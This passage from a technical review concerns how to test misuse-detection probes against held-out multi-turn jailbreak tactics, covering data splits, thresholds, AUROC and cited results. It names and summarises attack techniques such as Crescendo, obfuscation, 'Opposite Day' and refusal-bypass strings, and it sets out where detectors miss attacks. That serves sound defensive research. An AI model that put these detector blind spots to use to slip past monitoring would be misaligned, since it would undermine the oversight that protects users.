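The table below lists the tactics in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks alongside these strategies. The counts come from Sheta and colleagues, and the last column is an approximate match based on the definitions in the two papers.

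| Tactic in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | Conversations | What the attacker does | Closest SafeDialBench strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 156 | Buries harmful content among harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data | Reference attack, in part |
| Direct Request | 146 | Asks openly | None |
| Hidden Intention Streamline | 109 | Asks a series of questions that seem harmless one at a time | Topic change, probing question, reference attack |
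| Request Framing | 68 | Adds a fictional, urgent or emotional context | Scene construct, role play |
| Injection | 32 | Supplies a specific input to get a particular output | None |
| Output Format | 23 | Demands a certain style or format | None |
| Echoing | 3 | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement | None |

The categories also differ in kind. Hidden Intention Streamline is a plan for a whole conversation, Output Format is a property of the answer, and Direct Request involves almost no tactic. Leaving out Output Format changes the test conversations much less than leaving out Hidden Intention Streamline, so the two folds differ in difficulty regardless of the probe.

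One attack can get a different label in each scheme. As an example of Obfuscation, Li and colleagues show an "Opposite Day" prompt that uses unusual characters that look like ordinary letters. Judging by its name, the prompt also relies on inversion, so it would count as purpose reverse in SafeDialBench. Someone who trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on the other could believe that purpose reverse is new to the probe, even though the training data contained many examples under another name.

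The two datasets were also labeled differently. SafeDialBench's annotators chose a strategy before writing the first message, and reviewers later checked that the dialogue applied it correctly. Li and colleagues' red teamers could try anything for 30 minutes and afterwards named the dominant tactic. SafeDialBench should therefore contain purer examples of each tactic. The human jailbreaks have rougher labels but are probably closer to what an attacker would do.

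A held-out tactic can remain in the training data when attacks mix tactics. Li and colleagues say that a jailbreak can combine several tactics, although each submission has one label. One red teamer said a favorite stylized input worked very well with "Opposite Day" and other tricks. If the designer holds out Request Framing by its label, an attack labeled Obfuscation can stay in training even if it wraps its coded words in a short story. The probe has then been trained on fictional framing, so its held-out score will be too high.

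A stricter approach is to record every tactic that appears in a conversation. To hold out framing, the designer removes all conversations with any framing from training and tests on those where it dominates. This can remove much of the training data. If half of the attacks include some framing, half of the training attacks are lost. Alternatively, the designer can report two results, one that removes only the conversations in which the tactic dominates and one that removes every conversation in which it appears. A large difference between them would suggest that the probe had learned the tactic from conversations where it was present but not dominant.

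Closely related tactics raise the same concern. Topic change, probing question, Hidden Intention Streamline and Crescendo all move gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones. Leaving only one of them out of training tests the probe on a variation of tactics it was trained on. Leaving out the whole family is a harder test. Both tests are informative, as long as the designer decides which tactics belong to each family before seeing any scores.

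Folds can also be uneven in size. In Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, Obfuscation has 156 conversations and Echoing has three. Sheta and colleagues left Echoing out of their per-tactic results. Output Format has only 23 conversations, so each one moves its detection rate by more than four percentage points.

In human data, the tactic may also depend on the target model. One red teamer mainly used "Opposite Day" against the DERTA defense, while another found that it hardly ever worked against the LAT defense. Li and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so each defense has its own mix of tactics. Leaving out a tactic therefore changes the mix of defenses in the training data, which is another reason to count the combinations first.

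### Named attacks are bundles

Synthetic data seems to offer an easy way out, since the designer can use the name of the attack software as the tactic. But a name like Crescendo covers several separate choices. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, take multi-turn attacks apart into five modules:

- an attack strategy, the overall plan for the conversation;
- a prompt generator, which writes the messages;
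- a refinement step, which rewrites a message that failed;
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop;
- an evaluation function, which judges the replies.

In their breakdown, Crescendo uses a fixed strategy, writes each message in response to the last reply, and retries after refusals. Foot-In-The-Door, an attack that builds on small acts of compliance, also has a fixed strategy and reacts to refusals, but it writes all its messages in advance. X-Teaming makes a new plan for each attack and uses the judge's scores to guide it.

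If the designer holds out Crescendo but trains on Foot-In-The-Door, Crescendo's strategy is new to the probe but its way of handling refusals is not. That could matter because retries and stopping rules affect conversation length and the number of refusals left in the transcript. Zhang and colleagues also combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack, CrescendoX. A probe trained on both original attacks would already have seen those parts in its training data.

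It is therefore better to have separate labels for the strategy, the attacker model that writes the messages, and the flow control (the rules for retrying and stopping). To hold out a strategy alone, the designer runs several strategies with the same attacker model and flow control. The attacker model needs its own label because the same software can run with different language models.

### Harmless conversations need the same grouping

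A matched negative belongs in the same block as the attack it resembles. The fraudulent letter to pensioners and the large-print letter share three of their four messages. If the fraud is in training and the large-print letter is in the test, the probe may raise a false alarm because it learned to treat the shared messages as an attack. In the reverse case, it may miss the fraud because it learned that the topic was harmless.

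Ordinary harmless texts that appear in both the training and test data tend to improve the probe's score instead. Liu's search found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code texts in PIGuard's training data. A detector that has learned that a text is harmless will rarely flag it in the test, so the measured false positive rate is too low. In a log of real chats, one person may start many similar conversations, so the designer should keep each person's conversations on the same side of the split if the log identifies users.

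Harmless conversations can also contain the held-out factor. If you remove an attacker model's attacks from training, you also have to remove the harmless conversations it wrote. Otherwise the probe could learn to treat that model's style as a sign of harmlessness and miss the model's attacks. Similarly, holding out Crescendo means removing the harmless Crescendo-style conversations about sourdough from training. The removed conversations that have test goals are then used in the test set.

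Suppose each of the 600 attacks has a harmless twin with the same topic, tactic and writer. If one tactic and ten goals are held out, the training set has 400 attacks and 400 twins, and the test set for the held-out tactic has 20 of each. Twenty harmless conversations are too few to measure a false positive rate near 1%, so the test also needs a large set of ordinary chats that were not used in training.

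### When a source contains only attacks

SafeDialBench and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks contain no harmless conversations. If either is the only test source, a probe that flags every conversation scores 100%, and the false positive rate and AUROC are undefined. Kulkarni leaves both metrics blank for SafeDialBench.

If every training conversation from a source is an attack, a probe can learn to recognise the source's style instead of the attacks. Kulkarni's training set included 300 SafeDialBench conversations, all of them attacks, and the test set included another 200, of which the probes detected 99.5–100%. Kulkarni takes this as evidence that the probes handle structured attacks well, but a probe that had learned only the benchmark's style could have scored just as high.

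Adding harmless conversations from another source makes it possible to compute an AUROC, but the result depends heavily on which conversations the designer picks. Sheta and colleagues compared the 537 human jailbreaks with 183 synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, and their gradient-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 real chats from the WildChat collection, matched to the attacks by number of turns, the same detector reached 0.76. At the same threshold, it flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats and 90.9% of the real ones.

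The synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, so length may have helped separate them from the attacks and raised their AUROC. The WildChat sample contained some real jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues left in as part of normal traffic, and these may have lowered the 0.76 a little.

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks also lacks the models' replies, which Li and colleagues removed before publishing. If the harmless chats keep their replies, a probe can learn to label a chat by whether it contains any. Sheta and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the user's messages in both sets. A designer who needs whole conversations could have the target model write new replies for both sets. This makes the conversations somewhat less realistic, since a user's next message may refer to something missing from the new reply.

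The best remedy is to produce harmless conversations by the same process as the attacks. For SafeDialBench, Cao and colleagues had annotators choose one of 22 scenarios, a type of harm and a strategy, then play the user while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM replied. Those annotators could pursue harmless goals with the same scenarios, strategies and assistants, and submit the conversations to the same reviews.

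Where that is impossible, the designer can fix the threshold on training data and report the detection rate on the attack-only source alongside the false positive rate on separate harmless collections. The same caution applies to results for individual datasets, such as those in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which leaves out one of 18 datasets of single prompts at a time. On a dataset with only attacks, accuracy is the detection rate and does not measure false alarms.

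## How should a held-out test be scored so that a drop can be explained?

Suppose a probe detects 95% of attacks that use familiar tactics and 70% of attacks that use a held-out tactic. The probe may have memorized features of the familiar tactics, but there are other explanations. The held-out tactic may be harder to detect even for a probe trained on it. The scores may have shifted so that the old threshold no longer fits. If the tactic comes from a new source, that source may label harm differently. Removing the tactic from the training set also left the probe with fewer examples to train on.

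To tell these apart, the designer changes one thing at a time and runs the test again.

| Possible explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe depends on features of the training tactics | Put the tactic into training, without making the training set larger | Detection rises |
| The tactic is harder for this kind of probe | The same change | Detection stays low |
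| The scores shifted | Reset the threshold on separate harmless conversations from the new source | Detection and false positives return to about their earlier levels |
| The new source labels harm differently | Relabel a sample of test conversations by the training rule | Many apparent errors disappear |
| The training set is smaller | Remove equally many attacks at random, from all tactics | Detection falls about as far |

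### The reference score

Say the reference score is 74%. The generalisation gap is then 74 − 70 = 4 percentage points, and the full drop splits into two parts:

95 − 70 = (95 − 74) + (74 − 70) = 21 + 4

Only 4 of the 25 points are due to holding the tactic out. A probe trained on the tactic still loses the other 21, so unfamiliarity can't explain them. If the reference score were 94%, the same held-out score of 70% would mean that unfamiliarity accounted for 24 points.

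The two probes should differ only in whether they trained on the tactic. In the earlier dataset of 600 attacks, the held-out probe trained on 400 attacks covering 40 goals. The reference probe can also use the 80 attacks that apply the held-out tactic to those 40 goals, for a total of 480. To keep the training sets the same size, the designer draws 400 of the 480 at random. Training another probe on all 480 shows how much the extra data helps.

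Both probes also need thresholds that give the same false positive rate, because otherwise a looser threshold could look like better detection. Differences in the test data can also mislead. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares held-out accuracy with accuracy on each dataset's official test split, but the two are measured on different samples. For one dataset of password-extraction attacks, the official split has 27,728 prompts and the held-out test has 10,114. Part of any difference in accuracy may therefore come from the choice of prompts.

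The remaining 21 points may be lost because the tactic is hard for every probe, or because the reference probe was trained on too few examples of it. About a sixth of that probe's training attacks, roughly 67 of 400, use the tactic. Training a third probe only on that tactic would show whether more examples help.

### A reference test on real attacks

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on single-turn jailbreaks. Their main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts and flags unusual patterns. It is not a probe. They looked at SAA, an attack that puts a harmful request into a template and adds a string meant to get past the model's refusals.

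They replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-like prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts, so the reference set stayed the same size. Each time, they reset the threshold to allow 5% false positives.

| Target model | SAA detected, ordinary replacements | SAA detected, SAA-like replacements | Eleven other attacks, ordinary replacements | Eleven other attacks, SAA-like replacements |
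|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, almost all of the failure came from the absence of SAA in the reference data. On Mistral, adding SAA to that data slightly lowered detection of SAA and badly hurt detection of the other attacks. A generalisation gap can therefore be negative, and the report should also include the reference probe's results on familiar tactics.

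The SAA test prompts all make the same underlying request, so the two scores of 100% are closer to one repeated success than to hundreds of separate ones. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests. With the original reference data, MTK caught 0.7% of them on Llama-3. When the team removed the added string but kept the requests, it caught 96.9%. Removing one part of a tactic in this way can show which part defeats the detector.

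### When the labels or the mix of examples change

A new source may label some text as an attack that the training data would label harmless. For example, when *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested text classifiers for prompt injection, the classifiers at first gave the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark about the same scores as its harmless documents. Many of the "attacks" were ordinary instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, and a detector that gives them a low score is arguably right. Biswas removed those categories before computing the final results.

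Judgements of harm also depend on the standard used. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 replies that counted as harmful under HarmBench, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. A designer can have annotators apply the training data's labelling rule to a sample of test conversations without seeing the probe's scores. If they label most of the missed attacks harmless, the drop comes mainly from a difference between the training and test labels.

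There is also a general statistical method for dividing up a drop. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. Their method finds the kinds of people common to both states and splits the increase in error into three parts:

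- Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia.
- People with the same characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states.
- Maryland has people who were rare or absent in the training data, and the model predicts them badly.

Reweighting the existing data may fix the first problem. Fixing the second may require new labels or input features, and fixing the third requires examples of the missing people.

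The method needs examples that could plausibly have come from either dataset, and a held-out attack source may have almost none. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the original attacks from each new set, and it separated them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99–1.00), even for a set of jailbreaks that the detectors handled well. How easily a classifier can separate two sources is therefore a poor guide to how far detection will fall, and the reference score is usually the more practical test.

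### Why AUROC can stay high while the threshold fails

If a probe scores each of 100 attacks higher than 930 of 1,000 harmless conversations and lower than the other 70, its AUROC is 0.93. A threshold that allows 5% false positives lies above all the attacks, so the probe detects none of them. Allowing 7% lets the designer set the threshold below the attacks, and the probe then detects them all.

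Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at some thresholds. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, but it detected only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. On Mistral, their logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.968 for SAA, but it detected 46.6% of the attacks at the 5% threshold and none at the 1% threshold.

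AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including the many that no developer would accept. The probe with the highest AUROC may therefore not be the best one to use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) changed the training objective of a probe that predicts refusals to concentrate on false positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% false positive rate lowered detection.

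A threshold can also fail because harmless conversations from the new source score higher. Tehabsim and colleagues set their linear probe's threshold to give 5% false positives on Dolly. The probe then flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. When they reset the threshold using other ToxicChat prompts, average detection across twelve attacks fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The higher detection rates had depended on a false-positive rate well above the intended 5%.

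*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes the same problem with thresholds in an activation-based detector of compliance when it was moved between 20 domains. AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but a threshold meant for 5% false positives gave a median of 7% in other domains and 26–31% in the worst 5% of cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets.

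Comparing the detection rate and false positive rate at the old threshold with those after the threshold is reset shows whether a shift in scores explains a drop. The reset needs only harmless conversations from the new source, separate from those in the test. If the probe does well at the new threshold, changing the threshold is enough to fix the drop; otherwise, too many attacks and harmless conversations have overlapping scores.

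*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) combined several of these checks on single requests. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless data, then tested them on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. The original thresholds still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones.

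Resetting the thresholds on other matched pairs still left an average error of 23–33% across the two classes, where guessing would give 50%. A bad threshold was therefore only part of the problem. New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs could make the distinction in all three models he tried. The models' activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original probes had not learned to use it from their training data.

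### Misses that look like confident passes

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 10% of the inputs it scores at 0.1 are attacks. Biswas studied what happens to calibration when attacks change, using three released text classifiers for prompt injection rather than activation probes. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to give 1% false positives on one dataset, then used the same threshold on four other kinds of data.

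The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. Where there were at least ten misses, their average score was about 0.001 to 0.01. Low thresholds partly explain these low scores, as Biswas notes, because every missed attack had to score below a threshold that was itself between 0.004 and 0.028. Still, most misses scored well below the threshold, so a rule that sends only borderline cases to a second check would not catch them.

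Calibration error is usually averaged over attacks and harmless texts together, so it can be low even when a classifier misses attacks. One classifier had an error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The 0.907 shows how low the attacks scored, but it doesn't prove poor calibration. Attacks made up about 7% of that test, so a useless detector that scored every text at 0.07 would be calibrated overall and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks.

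Biswas also reset the classifiers' thresholds for attacks hidden in documents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifiers still missed 68–100% of these attacks. One classifier's miss rate rose from 65–69% to 98–99% because its old threshold had flagged 40% of harmless documents.

A language model prompted as a judge kept an AUROC of 0.909 on one group of these attacks but missed 80.5% of that group. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold. That may be right, since the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, but the experiment that reset thresholds covered only the three classifiers, not the judge. The SAA results show that an AUROC above 0.9 does not guarantee good detection even at a well-set threshold.

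### What a false positive rate means for reviewers

Take the earlier example of a probe that detects 90% of attacks when 1 conversation in 1,000 is misuse. If its false positive rate is 2% instead of 1%, only about 4% of its flags are correct. In general, with a share m of misuse, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f:

share of flags that are correct = m·d / (m·d + (1 − m)·f)

If a new tactic lowers detection to 70%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 4.3% to 3.4%. If a change in harmless traffic instead raises the false positive rate to 10%, that share falls to 0.9% and reviewers get almost five times as many flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 90% detection, nearly half of the flags would be correct.

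Held-out results should include the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as the 1% that Tehabsim and colleagues recommend, and the false positive rate that the threshold produced on the held-out data. Even 1% may be too high if a flag blocks the user rather than starting a second check that uses little compute.

Establishing a low false positive rate takes many harmless conversations. Suppose a designer sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless conversations. If more than 5% of all harmless conversations score above that threshold, then all n came from the lower 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^n. This probability drops below 5% at n = 59, the minimum that Gao gives for a 5% false positive rate at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 299 for a 1% rate. The conversations must be independent and come from the traffic the probe will monitor.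 Using more of them allows a lower threshold.

One of Gao's datasets, which covers web browser agents, had only 23 independent harmless groups for setting the threshold. Gao set no threshold and treated the resulting lack of alarms as a missing result rather than a false positive rate of zero.

### How much a few attacks or tactics can show

If a probe detects 16 of 20 attacks, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). A test this small can't show a generalisation gap of four points, because each attack changes the detection rate by five points.

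Comparing two probes on the same attacks helps, because only the attacks on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores. With 50 test attacks, scores of 74% and 70% are 37 and 35 detections. The reference probe might have caught three attacks that the other missed, and missed one that the other caught. A three-to-one split in so few disagreements could easily be due to chance.

Small samples do not explain every difference. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents facing prompt injection, a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the probability of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. A real shift in distribution is therefore the more likely explanation.

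Twenty variations on one request provide less evidence than twenty separate requests, because related conversations are not independent. If uncertainty is estimated by repeatedly resampling the test data, each draw should therefore take whole groups of related conversations. Gao resampled whole cases, and Schwarz kept each harmful request together with its harmless partner.

To estimate how well a probe will do on tactics in general, you need many held-out tactics. Suppose six held-out tactics have generalisation gaps of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 40 points. The mean gap is 10, but its 95% t-interval runs from about −6 to 26. Adding thousands of conversations to each tactic would measure the six gaps more precisely, but the estimate would still rest on only six tactics. Even this interval is rough, because the folds share most of their training data and the tactics aren't a random sample of all possible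 ones.

The choice of training examples adds more uncertainty. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew MTK's reference prompts at random, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the released software with 50 random seeds. The developers' chosen seed gave the best average AUROC on three of the four models and the second best on the other. A designer should train each probe on several random draws and report the range.

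### Results for each fold

Averaging the folds would hide the 40-point gap in the example above, which may be the most useful finding. Results should therefore list each fold separately, with the numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, the detection rate at the chosen false positive rate, the actual false positive rate, the reference score and an interval. The text should also mention the worst fold.

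Accuracy is especially misleading across folds. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, one model's accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% and averaged 81.8%. The 42.8% is the detection rate on HarmBench, which has only attacks, while the 99.6% is the share of harmless Dolly prompts that the probe did not flag. The average therefore mixes missed attacks with false alarms.

Computing an AUROC for a fold requires both attacks and harmless examples, and computing a false positive rate requires harmless examples. Eleven of the 17 held-out datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* have only one class, so the study pools the scores from all folds and computes a single AUROC.

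An AUROC pooled across folds compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. Each fold has its own probe, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in each. If one probe gives lower scores overall, the pooled AUROC can fall even though every probe ranks its own test examples correctly. The pooled AUROC can also look high when most of the comparisons are between datasets that are easy to tell apart. Scoring the same harmless conversations with every fold's probe avoids the first problem, as long as none of those conversations was used in training.

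## How well do probes detect attacks by an unseen tactic or attacker model?

No full set of results seems to exist for multi-turn misuse probes, giving the detection rate, false positive rate and a reference score for each tactic and each attacker model left out of training. Partial tests cover single-turn jailbreaks, three multi-turn attack frameworks and detectors that are not probes. The single-turn results are poor and the multi-turn results are moderate, but the tests use different labels and measures, so this doesn't mean that probes generalise better to multi-turn attacks.

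### Leaving out one jailbreak method at a time

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. One method writes in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, and another, prefix injection, tells the model to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. Every attack is a single prompt. The team ran the prompts on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and a grading model judged whether each answer was harmful. They trained probes to predict that judgement from the activation of the prompt's last token.

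When a random split put every attack method in both the training and test sets, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the prompts had succeeded. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%. Accuracy often fell below 50%, and only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. Mistral was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy.

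These figures measure how well probes predict whether a jailbreak works, not what the user wants. All 300 requests are harmful, so if leetspeak gets a bomb recipe out of the model and prefix injection doesn't, the two prompts have opposite labels even though the intent is the same. A probe that recognised harmful intent perfectly would give every prompt a high score and be right half the time, so the low accuracy on unseen methods can't show that intent detection fails to transfer. It does show that what predicts one method's success often doesn't predict another's, which is plausible because leetspeak disguises the words while prefix injection commits the model to an answer.

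An accuracy below 50% could have two causes, which accuracy alone can't distinguish. The probe may have learned a pattern that reverses under the new method. For example, it may have learned that long prompts succeed, when the new method works best with short ones. Or the new prompts may all resemble the successful prompts in training, while most of them fail. In that case, the probe may still rank the prompts correctly, and a new threshold would help.

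Some folds probably had few successes to test on. The best method against Llama-3.2-3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300. The median method worked 26% of the time on Mistral and 2–10% of the time on the other four models, so Mistral's probes had more successes to learn from. This may partly explain why Mistral was the exception, although Kirch and colleagues say it also differed in having no safety fine-tuning.

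When Kirch and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards what a nonlinear probe associated with successful attacks, the share of harmful answers to plain harmful requests nearly doubled. A probe can therefore find something that affects the model's behaviour and still fail on an attack method it was not trained on.

### Transfer between three multi-turn frameworks

The closest multi-turn test comes from Husieva and Alvarez, who used three attack frameworks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming), all with GPT-4o as the attacker. Their training goals were 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs them by topic. They ran each framework 20 times per goal against each of the three target models, for up to ten turns per run. The benign goals produced ordinary dialogues.

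For each framework and target model, they took the activation at the last token of the attacker's final message and computed a direction:

v = (mean activation for harmful goals) − (mean activation for benign goals)

The probe gives a new conversation with activation x the score v · x, and its weights come directly from the two means. Because the goals are paired by topic, the shared topic largely cancels in the subtraction. Without the pairs, v could measure topic, such as whether a conversation is about chemistry.

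The test used 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset, WildJailbreak. To avoid goals like those used in training, Husieva and Alvarez discarded the half of the candidates most similar to any item in JailbreakBench. The goals are therefore new in every comparison, and the only difference is whether the training and test conversations come from the same attack framework. On ActorAttack conversations, for example, the direction computed from ActorAttack gives the reference score, and the direction computed from Crescendo gives a held-out score.

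Directions generally worked best on the attack framework they were derived from. Husieva and Alvarez describe the AUROC on other frameworks as moderate, and it was lower when X-Teaming was involved. X-Teaming makes a new plan for each attack, so its average direction may blend several kinds of conversation, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The cosine similarities between the directions were low to moderate, on a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The Crescendo and ActorAttack directions were the most alike, and the X-Teaming direction was the furthest from the other two.

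Husieva and Alvarez also computed two directions without real multi-turn attacks, so every multi-turn tactic in the test was new. One direction came from the same JailbreakBench goals asked outright in a single message, and the other from those goals placed after several harmless filler turns. The direction from real multi-turn attacks had the highest AUROC overall, and the other two were less reliable, especially in early layers. Since filler turns did not close the gap, the content of the attacker's earlier messages probably matters more than how late in the conversation the request comes.

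The scores may be too high because the benign and harmful test goals aren't matched by topic, as the training goals are. The benign goals include the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame and why Napoleon invaded Russia, while the harmful goals include phishing and an atomic bomb. A direction that responds to dangerous subjects in general could separate many of these without detecting intent. A few benign goals test for intent better, such as how to deceive the goalkeeper in a football video game.

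The results are also medians over eight layers, so they could understate how well a deployed probe would do, since it would normally use the best layer or a combination of layers. Finally, each direction comes from a single framework. A leave-one-out test, which trains on two frameworks and tests on the third, should be easier.

### How different directions can still transfer

Moderate transfer is compatible with low cosine similarity if harmful conversations from different frameworks share one feature but differ in several others.

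Take two imaginary frameworks, A and B, and suppose that only three numbers in the activation matter. In framework A, harmful conversations differ from harmless ones by (2, 3, 0) on average, and in framework B by (2, 0, 3). The first number is the shared feature, and each framework has one feature of its own. Within each class, every number varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

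(2 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3) / (√13 × √13) = 4/13 ≈ 0.31

To find how well direction A works on framework B, divide the gap between the mean scores of B's harmful and harmless conversations by the standard deviation of the scores. Call the result d. If the scores follow a normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Direction A gives d = √13 ≈ 3.6 on its own framework and d = 4/√13 ≈ 1.1 on framework B. Each transfer value is the original 3.6 multiplied by the cosine.

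| Direction used | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | Detection on B at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 0.99 | 0.78 | 11% |
| B's own | 0.78 | 0.99 | 90% |
| Shared feature only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 37% |

The last column shows why "moderate" transfer may not be good enough. At a 1% false positive rate, direction A misses almost nine in ten of B's attacks despite its AUROC of 0.78. Husieva and Alvarez report AUROC but no detection rates at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show how many attacks a transferred direction would catch in use.

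The example also shows that two directions with a low cosine can still be related. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so a value of 0.31 would be a strong sign that they have something in common. But if some numbers in the activation vary much more than others, the cosine is a poor guide to transfer, and the AUROC is more reliable.

Sampling error also lowers the cosine. Each direction is estimated from a limited number of conversations, so two estimates of the same true direction will not line up perfectly. For a baseline, one can split a single framework's data by goal and compute the cosine between the directions from the two halves. If the two halves of the Crescendo data had a cosine of only 0.6, then a cosine of 0.4 between Crescendo and ActorAttack would be fairly close to the baseline.

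Husieva and Alvarez suggest that harmfulness occupies a broader region of the activations and that each attack strategy uses different directions within it. Their data can't show that the strategies share a representation of intent, because GPT-4o wrote the user's side of every conversation. If GPT-4o phrases harmful requests differently from harmless ones, that habit would be present in all three frameworks and help a direction transfer between them, but it might be absent from attacks by another model.

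### Why Crescendo can look harmless from inside the model

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reported that models often represent their responses to Crescendo as more benign than harmful, especially as the number of turns increases. This earlier finding seems to contradict the idea that harmful conversations become easier to detect as they go on. The paper used it to help explain why circuit breakers, a defense that retrains a model to disrupt its own representations of harmful content, generally fail against multi-turn attacks.

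One difference between the two studies is that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's response, while Husieva and Alvarez took activations at the end of the attacker's message. In the earlier example of the letter to pensioners, the model's reply to the third message is a normal charity appeal, so the activations while the model writes it should look like those for any other charity appeal. The user doesn't make the fraudulent demand until the fourth message.

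The 2025 study also used a different measure. According to Husieva and Alvarez, it placed the responses in a space built from single-turn data, where a boundary separates harmful from benign. A response can fall on the benign side of that boundary and still differ from harmless conversations. Suppose the boundary is at 0.5, ordinary multi-turn chats score about 0.05, and Crescendo conversations score about 0.3. The boundary classifies all of them as benign, but a probe with a lower threshold could separate the two groups almost perfectly. A direction trained on multi-turn attacks may separate them even better.

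Husieva and Alvarez note that the 2025 study covered only five hand-made attacks on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They say it found that putting a whole Crescendo conversation into one message produced similar representations, so the content seemed to matter more than the division into turns. In their own experiment, putting the conversation into one message generally lowered the AUROC, and so did keeping only the current message. The results may differ because of the token position, or because a direction computed from ordinary conversations fits the single-message format badly.

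A probe that sees only the current message may therefore have little evidence to use. Results from Sheta and colleagues' gradient-based detector provide some support for this. The detector scores a sliding window of one or more user messages and keeps the highest score. With one-message windows, it performed at chance level on successful Crescendo attacks, compared with an AUROC of 0.76 on the human-written ones. With longer windows, it tended to score the Crescendo attacks lower than ordinary conversations.

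Their explanation is that a successful Crescendo attack keeps the user's messages close to harmless ones until the model produces the harmful text itself. A request to rewrite the last answer in more detail looks harmless unless the detector also processes that answer. A longer window of user messages still leaves out the model's answers.

The prompts that define the detector's harmful direction include neither group of attacks, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.50 is not a generalisation gap. No version of the detector has Crescendo in its reference data, so the score may have fallen because Crescendo is hard for this detector to catch rather than because it is unseen.

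Conversation length may also explain part of the drop. The harmless chats match the human attacks in length, and 1,260 of the 2,000 have at least four user turns, while the successful Crescendo attacks average 3.13 turns. Each conversation is scored by its highest-scoring window, which tends to raise the scores of longer conversations and makes the shorter attacks harder to distinguish from harmless chats.

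Results also varied greatly with the target model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the detector performed close to chance, and reading the whole history worked better than reading one message at a time, while the reverse was true on Llama. A result for an unseen tactic on one target model may therefore not hold for another.

### Does the layer affect how well a probe generalises?

If some of a model's layers encode the goal of a conversation and others its wording, probing a layer that encodes the goal might be a simple way to detect attacks that use new tactics. There is little reliable evidence on this.

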